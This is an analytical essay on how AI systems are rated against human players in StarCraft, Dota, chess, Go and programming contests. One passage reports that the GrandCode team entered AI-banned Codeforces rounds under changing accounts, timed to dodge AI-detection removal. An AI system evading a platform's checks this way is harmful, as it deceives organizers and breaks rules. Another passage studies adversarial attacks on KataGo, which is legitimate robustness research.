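Korzekwa dates the end of AI's progress through the human range in StarCraft to 2018, when AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa 5–0. That version didn't have to move a camera around the map as people do, and critics objected that it had superhuman speed and precision. In January 2019, MaNa beat a version that did use a camera. He exploited its failure to manage its units sensibly, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

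Later that year, AlphaStar played on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, under tighter limits. It saw the map through a camera view and could take at most 22 actions every five seconds, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). It played anonymously against people on the European ladder who had opted in. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* says the anonymity was meant to keep opponents playing their usual mix of strategies.

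StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units, and AlphaStar had a separate network for each race. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports results for three stages of training.

| Version | Games per race | Rating | Standing among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to imitate people | 30 | 3,699 on average | Above 84% |
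| After 27 more days of training | 60 | | Top 0.5% |
| After another 17 days (44 in total) | 30 | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835 | Above 99.8% |

The final version reached Grandmaster level with all three races. The comparison group was about 90,000 people who had played enough in recent months to be placed in a league. Grandmaster covers the top 200 players, or 0.22% of that group, so "Grandmaster" and "above 99.8%" describe nearly the same achievement.

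The middle version lost its anonymity after 50 games, and the team stopped that test while the rating was still rising. For the final version, they spread the games over several accounts. They also calculated its ratings from all the results together, using Blizzard's formula:

chance of winning = Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) / 568)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below the given value. A 200-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning, compared with 76% under the Elo formula, so a point on this ladder equals about half an Elo point. Vinyals and colleagues found that the ladder's formula closely matched actual win rates, both for AlphaStar and for people rated above 6,000.

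A rating based on thirty games has a 95% margin of error of about 250 points either way, even when opponents are evenly matched. The 227-point difference between Protoss and Terran could therefore be luck.

The team checked their calculation on the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who advised the project and had a rating of about 6,336. The formula gives AlphaStar a 46% chance of beating a player at that level when it plays Protoss, but only 19% when it plays Zerg. Against a player rated 7,000, its chances would be 10% as Protoss and 2% as Zerg.

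HotHardware's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* reported that 50 to 100 people could still beat AlphaStar. The European percentile also leaves out South Korea, which has its own ladder and has produced many of the game's champions. If the champion marks the top of the human range, and the program must play under these limits, the ladder test gives no reason to think that AI had crossed the whole range by 2019.

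### OpenAI Five's public games

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. In April 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then let anyone challenge it for four days. Its opponents, unlike AlphaStar's, knew they were playing an AI.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human team abandoned the game, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. People mostly abandoned games they were losing, so 99.4% may be closer to its true win rate.

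GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* presents this win rate as a share of players, but 99.4% is the share of games that OpenAI Five won. Twenty-nine teams, or 0.9%, beat it at least once. The win rate is not a percentile among Dota players either, because the opponents chose to take part and no matchmaking system selected them for strength. The games also used only 17 of Dota's 117 characters, so people could not use all the strategies they knew.

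People needed 459 games to get their first win against OpenAI Five. ONE Esports credits that win to Alpha Red, a professional Thai team. Another team won ten games in a row by avoiding large fights, attacking from several directions and using invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly. A team with an even chance of winning each game would win ten in a row once in 1,024 attempts on average, so this team had almost certainly found a method that worked repeatedly.

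Players also shared OpenAI Five's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord. It could not change its play in response, because its learning was switched off during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats ordinary scripted bots. Few teams won even once, which supports his claim. But the results also show that a program can win almost every game against the public and still lose consistently to opponents who have worked out how to beat it.

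AlphaStar's anonymous test could not show whether AlphaStar had the same problem because, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, the test did not directly measure how well opponents could exploit the system over repeated games.

### One chess network with two ratings

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess network trained on about 15 billion move evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. The network estimates how good each legal move is and plays the best one, without searching ahead. Its blitz rating on the website Lichess (for games with a few minutes per player) was 2895 when it played only humans and 2299 when it played almost entirely against bots.

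At chess programs' average pace of 43 points a year, the 596-point difference is nearly 14 years of progress. It is too large to plausibly be luck. The ratings come from 174 and 228 games, so each would have a margin of error of about 50 points if the opponents were evenly matched, and a wider one if they were much weaker.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations:

- People tend to resign when they are clearly losing, but bots play on. The network sometimes dithers in winning positions, which gives a bot a chance to recover.
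- Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups are almost separate rating pools and their numbers may not match.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots punish more reliably than people do.

The first explanation probably accounts for only part of the gap, because Ruoss and colleagues had already added a fix that let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in overwhelmingly winning positions. Chess masters who reviewed the games supported the third explanation, finding that most losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder.

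Stockfish's results show that the two ratings can't be on the same scale. The version that supplied the training evaluations was rated 2713 against bots, 182 points below the network's rating against humans. But in a separate tournament between programs, Stockfish was rated 412 points above the network, which gives it an expected score of 91% against the network.

Ruoss and colleagues tested only their largest network in games solely against humans. Testing Stockfish the same way would help separate the explanations. If its rating also rose by about 600 points, the mismatch between the pools would be the likely cause. If it rose much less, the network's style and mistakes would probably matter more.

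A Lichess rating of 2895 has been described as grandmaster level. It can't be meaningfully compared with Carlsen's record FIDE rating of 2882 without a conversion between the two lists. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains that Lichess uses Glicko-2, a rating system descended from Elo, and keeps separate ratings for different time limits. The average rating at the time was 1525, and 10% of players were above 2000.

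### Chess ratings for language models

Ruoss and colleagues also put a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, on Lichess. It reached a rating of 1755 in 181 games. Almost all of them were against bots, so the rating isn't directly comparable with those of people on the site, though it is above their average. We have no good reason to add the searchless network's 596-point gap, which would give 2351 against humans, because a language model may make different mistakes from that network.

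More recent ratings for chess networks have similar problems. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports a Lichess blitz rating of 1493 for its model, higher than 51% of the site's players, but only about seven of the model's 55 blitz games (13%) were against humans. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), parts of a chess network played only other bots. The site had few weak bots, so the weakest of these parts kept playing the same opponents.

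A program can play enough people to be rated on the results. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a test in which several chess programs played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people in a few weeks, and the programs' ratings are based directly on those games.

Another approach, used in *LLM CHESS*, the 2025 work mentioned earlier, is to have language models play a chess engine set to different skill levels. The models' ratings therefore depend on whether the engine's weaker settings play like people with the same ratings. An engine weakened by occasional random blunders, for example, could be easier or harder for a language model to beat than a human with the same rating.

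Tournaments among language models don't show how the models compare with human players. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) calls OpenAI's o3 the best reasoning model at chess because it won a 2025 exhibition, but that win only ranks o3 above the other models in the event.

### When a ladder rating is good evidence

Ladders work best for placing a program among ordinary and strong players. They offer thousands of opponents with different styles, researchers can check the rating formula against actual results, and no champion has to agree to a match. But a large pool of opponents helps only if the program plays enough of them, and AlphaStar's final version played just 30 games with each race.

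The evidence is weaker near the top, where there are fewer opponents of similar strength. Ladder games also have lower stakes than tournament games. AlphaStar's opponents played for the usual rating points but no prize money, and professionals may not have prepared as carefully as they would for a championship.

Anonymity makes the games more typical of normal play, which helps in estimating a program's current place on the ladder. But it also stops people from studying the program. A researcher who wants to know whether AI has passed the best humans should therefore add a long series of games against top players who know they are facing a program and can review its earlier games.

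Time limits matter more in chess than in StarCraft, where everyone plays in real time. The searchless network needs about 0.06 seconds to evaluate a position, so it never runs short of time in blitz, as its human opponents often do. In games with two hours per player, people would make fewer mistakes but the network would choose the same moves, so its rating would probably be lower.

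## How are AI systems rated against competitive programmers?

Codeforces, a programming contest site, has its own Elo-style ladder, but everyone in a contest works on the same problems. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the site has held contests several times a week since 2010. AI developers often report Codeforces ratings for their models. Few models have earned these ratings by competing on the ladder, the way AlphaStar earned its rating in StarCraft II. Researchers usually estimate them from past contests, in one of two main ways.

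### How a contest works

In a typical round, people have two hours or a little longer to solve six to nine problems of increasing difficulty. They submit programs to the site, which runs each one on hidden tests. A program counts only if it passes every test within strict time and memory limits. Earlier solutions earn better scores, and each failed attempt before the successful one lowers the score.

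Codeforces splits its rounds into divisions by rating. Division 1 is for people rated at least 1900, and Divisions 2, 3 and 4 are for people rated up to about 2100, 1600 and 1400. Some rounds combine Divisions 1 and 2. After a round, Codeforces also rates each problem.

The hidden tests matter because publicly available ones miss many errors. In the problem collection Google DeepMind built for its AlphaCode system, about 4% of programs that passed every test were wrong and about 42% were too slow.

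### Placing a model in the standings

Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CODEELO*, work out where a model would have finished among the people in a contest. They then find the rating that makes this finish the expected one, which is a kind of performance rating. If n people with ratings r1 to rn enter and the model comes in place m, its rating r is the solution of

m = sum over all n people of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − ri)/400))

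Each term is the chance, under the Elo formula, that one person finishes ahead of the model. A higher r makes every term smaller, so a computer can solve for r by trying higher and lower values.

Suppose a model finishes second in a contest with four people. The table tries two ratings for it.

| Person's rating | Chance of beating a model rated 1300 | Chance of beating a model rated 1500 |
|---|---|---|
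| 1200 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 1400 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 1600 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 1800 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Sum | 2.80 | 2.00 |

The sum has to equal 2, so the model's rating is 1500.

Strictly speaking, the sum is the expected number of people ahead of the model, and its expected place is one higher. For a model in second place, the sum should therefore be 1, which would give a rating of about 1758. The difference hardly matters in the middle of a large contest. If 1,000 people rated 1500 enter and the model comes 100th, a sum of 100 gives a rating of 1882 and a sum of 99 gives 1884. The difference matters a great deal for a model that comes first, as explained below.

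Quan and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested 33 models on 54 contests from May to November 2024 and averaged each model's ratings. A bot submitted the programs to Codeforces, so the models faced the same hidden tests as people. Each model had up to eight attempts per problem. Failed attempts lowered the score as usual, but the models lost no points for time, because the team assumed the models would answer within the first minute. The team left out Division 1, where most models struggled with even the easiest problems.

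The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, had a rating of 1578, higher than those of about 89% of the site's users. Ratings from single contests varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points for most models, because solving one more problem can move a model far up the standings. Averaging over 54 contests reduces the standard error to about 50 points.

A rating's percentile depends on which users are counted. In Quan and colleagues' table, the median user is rated 1073, the 90th percentile is 1603, and a rating of 808 is at about the 31st percentile. OpenAI placed GPT-4o, with the same 808 rating, at the 11th percentile, presumably because it used a different group of users.

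### Fitting a rating to solved problems

The second method needs no standings. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Elo formula to problems instead of opponents, as in the six-year example earlier, to estimate the rating that best explains which problems the model solved.

A model's best-fitting rating is the one at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. Suppose a model attempts four problems rated 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400 and solves the first two. At a rating of 1800, its chances of solving the four problems are 0.97, 0.76, 0.24 and 0.03, which add up to 2, so the model gets 1800. If it had also solved the third, it would get about 2215.

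Zheng, Cheng and colleagues add a prior assumption that ratings follow a bell curve. This keeps the estimated rating finite for a model that solves every problem or none.

They argue that their method gives more credit for solving harder problems, even when two models have the same pass rate. This is true only if the models attempted different problems. For example, o4-mini-high, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that reasons for longer, solved 75% of one type of problem, with an average rating of 1777, and 37% of another, with an average rating of 2629. Its own rating was 1923 on the first type and 2495 on the second, because the second was much harder. When two models attempt the same problems, their ratings depend only on how many each one solves. In the four-problem example, a model that solved only the two hardest would also get 1800.

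This method ignores speed. Some developers instead assume that a model types instantly when they place it in the standings, which Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimate adds 200 to 300 points. But people in real contests get credit for speed, and a model that answers in a minute would earn it too.

The number of attempts and access to tools make a bigger difference. OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and access to a terminal, where it could run its programs. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues gave o4-mini-high one attempt and no tools, and it rated 2116. At medium effort, o4-mini's rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suspect that tools explain most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to OpenAI's figure, though the lower effort setting may explain some of it. People can also compile and test their programs before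 submitting them, so the test with tools is arguably the fairer comparison.

### How much the settings move a rating

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, measured three other sources of error. They collected 260 problems from 37 Codeforces contests held from February to September 2025, and had language models write most of the 13,691 tests. They used the standings method to rate five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Each experiment used eight of the contests, two from each division.

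The first source is the order of submissions. If a model writes several programs for a problem and one is correct, its score depends on how many wrong ones are submitted first. Moving the correct program from last to first raised a rating by as much as 394 points, for Qwen3 in one Division 2 round. The effect was usually much smaller, averaging 17 points for DeepSeek V3.1 with three programs per problem and 70 with nine. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) deals with this by using the expected penalty instead of the penalty from one order.

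The second is the choice of division. DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. Chance could account for much of this. If these models' ratings vary from contest to contest as much as those of the models in CodeElo, the difference between two averages of two contests each has a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. About 1 in 20 such differences would then exceed two standard deviations, or 600 to 1,000 points, by chance, and 1,122 is the largest of 30 possible differences (five models, with six pairs of divisions each).

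Larger samples show that the division does matter, although the pattern differs between models.

| Division | Average problem rating in CodeElo | o1-mini (CodeElo) | o4-mini-high (LiveCodeBench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1276 | 1792 | 2052 |
| 3 | 1436 | 1906 | 2091 |
| 2 | 1779 | 1541 | 2174 |
| 1 and 2 combined | 2106 | 1197 | 1840 |
| 1 | 2533 | Not tested | 2040 |

In CodeElo's percentile table, o1-mini would rank above 96% of users if rated only on Division 3 rounds, but above 58% if rated only on combined rounds.

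The third source is luck from run to run. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 over the eight contests in its first run, 1503 in its second and 1483 in its third, a range of 349 points. Kimi K2's averages differed by at most about 30 points. In a single Division 1 contest, DeepSeek V3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and that problem was worth 1,348 points.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues used their own tests instead of the site's, so some wrong programs may have passed and raised the ratings. This is a problem for estimating the models' true ratings, but it matters less for comparing the same model under different settings.

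Published ratings of the model DeepSeek-R1 differ. The first report on it gave a rating of 2029, a later report gave the same version 1530, and LiveCodeBench Pro gives it 1442. In CodeElo's percentile table, those ratings correspond to the 98th, 87th and 82nd percentiles.

A model's rating can also depend on when the contests were held. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's rating fell from a peak above 2300 to around 1900 in more recent rounds, although the model had not changed. They suggest that problem writers may have started choosing problems that are hard for models.

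### From AlphaCode to first place

AlphaCode ranked near the middle of competitors in 2022. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives its rating as about 1300 and places it in the top 54% of competitors, which is the 46th percentile. But in CodeElo's table, a rating of 1300 is at about the 67th percentile. The percentiles may differ because the comparison groups are different, or because Codeforces' users changed between 2022 and 2024.

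The same problem affects AlphaCode 2, which Google DeepMind placed at the 85th percentile in 2023. Among the users in CodeElo's table, that percentile corresponds to a rating of 1478. If AlphaCode 2's comparison group was as strong as AlphaCode's seems to have been, the 85th percentile would correspond to a higher rating. The percentile alone is therefore poor evidence of how much AlphaCode 2 improved on AlphaCode.

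Google's rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, from February 2026, is the highest of the estimates discussed here. Li, Sun and colleagues report that this rating corresponded to eighth place in the world, but point out that the system worked on past problems instead of competing live. People had usually published solutions to those problems by the time Google announced the rating, so a model may have seen them in training or be able to find them online.

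A rating that high also depends on a few very hard problems. A system rated 3455 should solve 99.8% of problems rated 2400 and 93% of those rated 3000, so results on these would barely distinguish it from a system rated 3700. Problems rated 3500, of which it should solve 44%, are much more informative, but contests contain few.

AI ratings rose from about 1300 to 3455 in roughly four years, an average of 540 points a year. At that pace, the 499-point difference between DeepSeek-R1's first two published ratings equals about 11 months of progress.

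GrandCode, a system of several cooperating models, competed live in three consecutive Codeforces rounds in March 2026 and came first in all of them.

| Round | Division | Date | Score in the standings | Time to finish all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087 | 2 | March 21 | 8,334 | 51 of 120 minutes |
| 1088 | 1 and 2 combined | March 28 | 15,008 | 101 of 150 minutes |
| 1089 | 2 | March 29 | 9,506 | 57 of 135 minutes |

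Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that AI now surpasses the strongest human programmers at the most competitive coding tasks. GrandCode won three rounds in a row, but two of them were in Division 2, which is meant for people rated up to about 2100. Stronger people can enter out of competition, and they report that GrandCode beat several of the site's top-ranked users, but only Round 1088 counted toward the best players' ratings. Three straight wins are also compatible with a system that wins as few as 37% of such rounds.

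The entries broke the site's rules. Since September 2024, Codeforces has banned AI tools in rated rounds, including for people who enter out of competition, although it can't check whether entrants comply. GrandCode entered each round under a different account name. Li, Sun and colleagues explain that the site removes accounts it suspects of using AI, so they waited until the human contestants had nearly finished, then submitted all the solutions from one account.

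The GrandCode paper also reports higher scores, such as 9,269 instead of 8,334 in the first round. These scores are based on solutions that the team submitted separately, as soon as each was ready, and they leave out some penalties for failed attempts. GrandCode came first even without the extra points. A more serious weakness is that the organizers didn't know an AI was competing, so they couldn't supervise it or confirm that it worked without human help.

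### Contests that invited AI

The AtCoder World Tour finals are better evidence because the organizers knew about the AI and the opponents were among the best in the world. The finals have a heuristic division, where contestants try to get the best score on one open-ended problem, and an algorithm division, where they look for exact, efficient solutions to several mathematical problems.

In the 2025 heuristic final, an OpenAI model led for most of the ten hours but finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models weren't good enough to enter the algorithm division that year.

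A year later, OpenAI won both divisions. The organizers chose a heuristic problem meant to favor people, but OpenAI still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. In the algorithm division, OpenAI solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points to the best finalist's 4,300. Two of the problems were too hard for any of the 12 human finalists.

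The Decoder reports that the system had no internet access and needed about three hours to solve one of the hardest problems. An OpenAI researcher said it usually solved everything from earlier contests in under an hour, and would have failed on most of these problems six months earlier. OpenAI sponsored the event, so some caution is warranted, but the match was public and the finalists knew they were competing against an AI.

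AI took about four years to go from the level of the median programming contest entrant to that of the champion, if AlphaCode marks the first in 2022 and the AtCoder finals mark the second in July 2026. This estimate is only approximate because the two results come from different sites and different kinds of contest.

A system can win a contest without being the best overall. On December 14, 2025, Sakana AI's ALE-Agent won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, with the organizer's permission. It made 4,773 calls to language models from OpenAI and Google and cost about $1,300 to run. But its rating over all its contests was 2592, which would have been 66th among active users. Using this win to date when AI reached the top of the human range would mean relying on the agent's best result.

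Student contests show a similar difference between general-purpose models and systems built to win. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 403 problems from 72 contests in 14 informatics olympiads. The best model, GPT-5, beat 82% of contestants on average and would have won gold in half of the contests. Only the best of its eight attempts at each problem counted.

Zou and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a Codeforces rating of 2414, based on the ratings of olympiad contestants whose Codeforces accounts they found. That rating is above the 99th percentile of Codeforces users, but GPT-5 was well below the 90th percentile in the olympiads themselves.

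OpenAI's system for the 2025 finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, combined GPT-5 with an experimental model. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's report that the system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. It solved 11 on the first attempt and the hardest on the ninth. The ICPC adds 20 penalty minutes for each failed attempt on a solved problem, so the eight failed attempts added 160 minutes, but penalty time only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems. A Google system, which started 10 minutes after the human teams, solved 10 problems.

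In 2026, Ficek and colleagues tested two NVIDIA systems on the same 12 problems. The systems solved an average of 9.4 and 9.6 problems. The human team in fourth place, which won gold, had solved nine.

NVIDIA's win at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, described earlier, had fewer outside checks. Ficek and colleagues ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public, and under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. But the olympiad didn't supervise the test or include it in the official results.

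The system also used up to 760 of NVIDIA's chips. It could write up to 1,800 programs for each problem and choose 50 to submit. Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison with equal limits on time and submissions but unequal resources. On the 2025 problems, where the gold medal threshold was 438 out of 600, an earlier version scored 304 with one program per problem and 502 with the full process.

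Luck had a smaller effect. A simpler version of the system, run five times after the 2026 contest, averaged 521.7 points. Its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run would have finished just behind the best contestant, who scored 498.27.

### When a system wins every contest

Once a system always beats its human opponents, contests against them can't measure how much better it is. In the CodeElo formula, the best possible value of m is 1. If 1,000 people rated 1500 enter a contest, any system that wins gets a rating of 2700. If 10,000 enter, it gets 3100, just because more people took part. Two systems that won all the same contests would have identical ratings, even if one would beat the other every time.

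The stricter version of the formula, in which the sum is the number of people ahead, gives the winner no finite rating, because no finite rating makes the expected number of people ahead zero. A perfect score in chess or Go causes the same problem.

Stronger opponents help only a little, because the CodeElo formula limits how far above them it can rate a winner. If the 12 AtCoder finalists were equally strong, an AI that beat them all would get a rating 417 points above theirs, however large its margin of victory.

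Ratings fitted to problems can go higher, because a system that beats everyone may still fail to solve some problems. But problem ratings also come from human results. Only a few people solve the hardest problems, which makes those ratings uncertain, and if nobody solves a problem, the results give only a minimum for its difficulty. In CodeElo's collection, problem ratings stop at 3500. A system that solved 20 problems with that rating in a row would probably be rated above 3800, but the results couldn't show how far above.

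The first convincing wins are still enough to date when AI passed the best humans, but measuring progress afterward requires something other than finishing position. Researchers could compare how long systems take to solve the same problems, or how much computing power they need. Heuristic problems may also stay useful for longer, because they often have no known best score. Contests between AI systems could extend the rating scale upward, but the gaps at the top would then depend only on results between programs, as in self-play ratings.

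## When does a single rating misplace an AI among humans?

The Elo model, like Grace's argument about AlphaGo Zero, assumes that rating leads add up across opponents. When they don't, a single rating can place an AI above people who beat it or below people it beats.

### Rock, paper and scissors

In the simplest case of intransitivity, one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each player always beats one opponent and always loses to the other. All three score 50% overall, so they get equal ratings, and the formula gives each player a 50% chance of winning every game, even though the winner is certain.

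Now suppose more scissors players join and everyone plays everyone else equally often. The new players always lose to rock, always beat paper, and draw with other scissors players. The table sets the rating of scissors at zero.

| Scissors players | Rock's rating | Paper's rating | Predicted chance that rock beats paper | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | +92 | −92 | 74% | 0% |
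| 3 | +158 | −158 | 86% | 0% |
| 10 | +384 | −384 | 99% | 0% |

If an AI always plays paper and the human champion always plays rock, the AI wins every game between them. In a pool with ten scissors players, the AI would still be rated 768 points below the champion. With one scissors player and ten rock players, it would be rated 384 points above the champion, a change of 1,152 points even though nobody plays any differently.

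### Adding a term for cycles

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) splits a table of results into a transitive part, which ratings can express, and a cyclic part, which they can't. It first converts each win probability into log-odds. A player's rating is its average log-odds against everyone. The differences between these ratings make up the transitive part, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. Elo can reproduce the results exactly only if, for any three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero.

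Their multidimensional Elo (mElo) gives each player a rating r and, in its simplest form, two further numbers, a and b. The chance that player i beats player j is

1 / (1 + e^−(ri − rj + ai × bj − bi × aj))

The ratings here use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 174 Elo points. If every player's a and b are zero, this is the ordinary Elo formula.

Suitable values for the rock, paper and scissors players are r = 0 for all three, with pairs (a, b) of (2, 0) for rock, (0, 2) for scissors and (−2, −2) for paper. The cyclic term for rock against scissors is then 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, which gives rock a 98% chance of winning. The term is also 4 for scissors against paper and for paper against rock, so the formula predicts all three favorites correctly.

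Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on eight Go programs. Three of them formed a cycle: AlphaGo using only its value network (which judges positions), AlphaGo using only its policy network (which suggests moves), and an older program called Zen.

| Game | Actual | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network beats policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
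| Zen beats value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gives the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. Part of mElo's advantage comes from fitting three numbers per program instead of one. But this makes AI progress harder to time, because a player with three numbers has no single place on the human range. Anyone claiming that an AI has passed an anchor must also specify against which opponents.

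Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging as another way to deal with copies. It finds a mix of players that no other mix beats on average, then scores everyone against that mix. Ten copies of one player share the weight that the single player would have had, so adding copies changes nobody's score.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. Some programs appeared better than humans on a plain average, but under Nash averaging the human tied for first with the best programs. They concluded that the collection favored games that suited the programs. The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method gives the same score to every player with any weight in its equilibrium mix of players. But it does show that the human was still hard to replace on some games.

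### Wrong orders without cycles

*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) uses a family of three-player games to show that a rating can also put players in the wrong order when there is no cycle. Suppose an AI beats both the world champion and an ordinary professional 55% of the time, while the champion beats the professional 95% of the time. The AI is the best of the three because it beats each of the others more often than not. But if all three play each other equally often, the champion scores 70% overall and the AI only 55%. Fitted Elo ratings put the champion 77 points ahead of the AI and predict that the champion will win 61% of the games between them, when the true figure is 45%.

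An AI that plays brilliantly but occasionally blunders against any opponent could have results like these. Its rating would then suggest that it passed the champion later than it did.

Bertrand and colleagues' remedy is to give each player a strength u and a consistency v:

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(vi × vj × (ui − uj)))

A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker players and reliably loses to stronger ones. In the example, the formula reproduces all three winning chances if the AI has a strength of 2 and a consistency of 0.083, the champion has 1 and 2.43, and the professional has 0 and 1.21. The AI now ranks first, with very low consistency. The formula works for games that are mostly transitive, and strength alone still gives a ranking, so it suits timing crossings better than mElo does.

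### Where cycles are most common

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues measured how much cycling occurs at different skill levels. For most of their games, they created about 1,000 programs by varying how far two standard search methods looked ahead and by changing the random choices. They included some programs that tried to lose, then worked out the result of every pairing.

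To sort the programs by skill, they found the mix that no program could beat on average and called its members the first cluster. They removed those programs and repeated the process with the rest until none were left. A program's cluster shows its skill, and the size of the cluster shows how much cycling there is at that level. Rock, paper and scissors would form one cluster of three, while players who fit the Elo model and differ in strength would each be in a separate cluster.

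The clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank toward both ends, like a spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues think this is because average players can choose among many styles, each with its own weaknesses, but there are few ways to play extremely well or to lose to everyone.

Their Go board was only 3×3 and their players were programs, but other researchers have found the same shape in records of ordinary games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it with skill measured by either Elo or win rate, but treated each rating band as one player and so couldn't detect cycles among individuals. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess).

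If this pattern holds generally, a single rating is more likely to give the wrong date for AI passing the median competitor than for AI passing the champion. But the clearest known failure of a single rating involves a Go program far stronger than any human champion.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. Each program played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

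The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and a simple rule against early passes stopped it completely. The second got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed at 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

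KataGo's strength depends on its "visits", a measure of how much it searches before each move. With 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues consider it much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of 623 Elo points, yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. If Elo leads added up across opponents, those amateurs would be more than 600 points stronger than KataGo, and so stronger than the world champion.

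People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the Go server KGS, and won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, received a two-stone handicap when he beat KataGo in 2026. Others have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs.

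### Defenses since 2022

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with these rings to start a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%. By May 2023, the original attacker had become almost ineffective, but training it further against the new KataGo restored much of its effectiveness.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network, which is built to detect local patterns, with a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

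| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 42% |
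| Transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers also changed between 2023 and 2024, so the win rates don't show whether KataGo became easier or harder to beat. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and runs into a rule against repeating positions. More search weakens this attack considerably. It also weakens some ring attacks. For example, one new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

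All the defenses worked well against attacks the program had already faced, and they made new attacks harder to find. None stopped attackers trained specifically against the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also report that a human expert could carry out several of the attacks.

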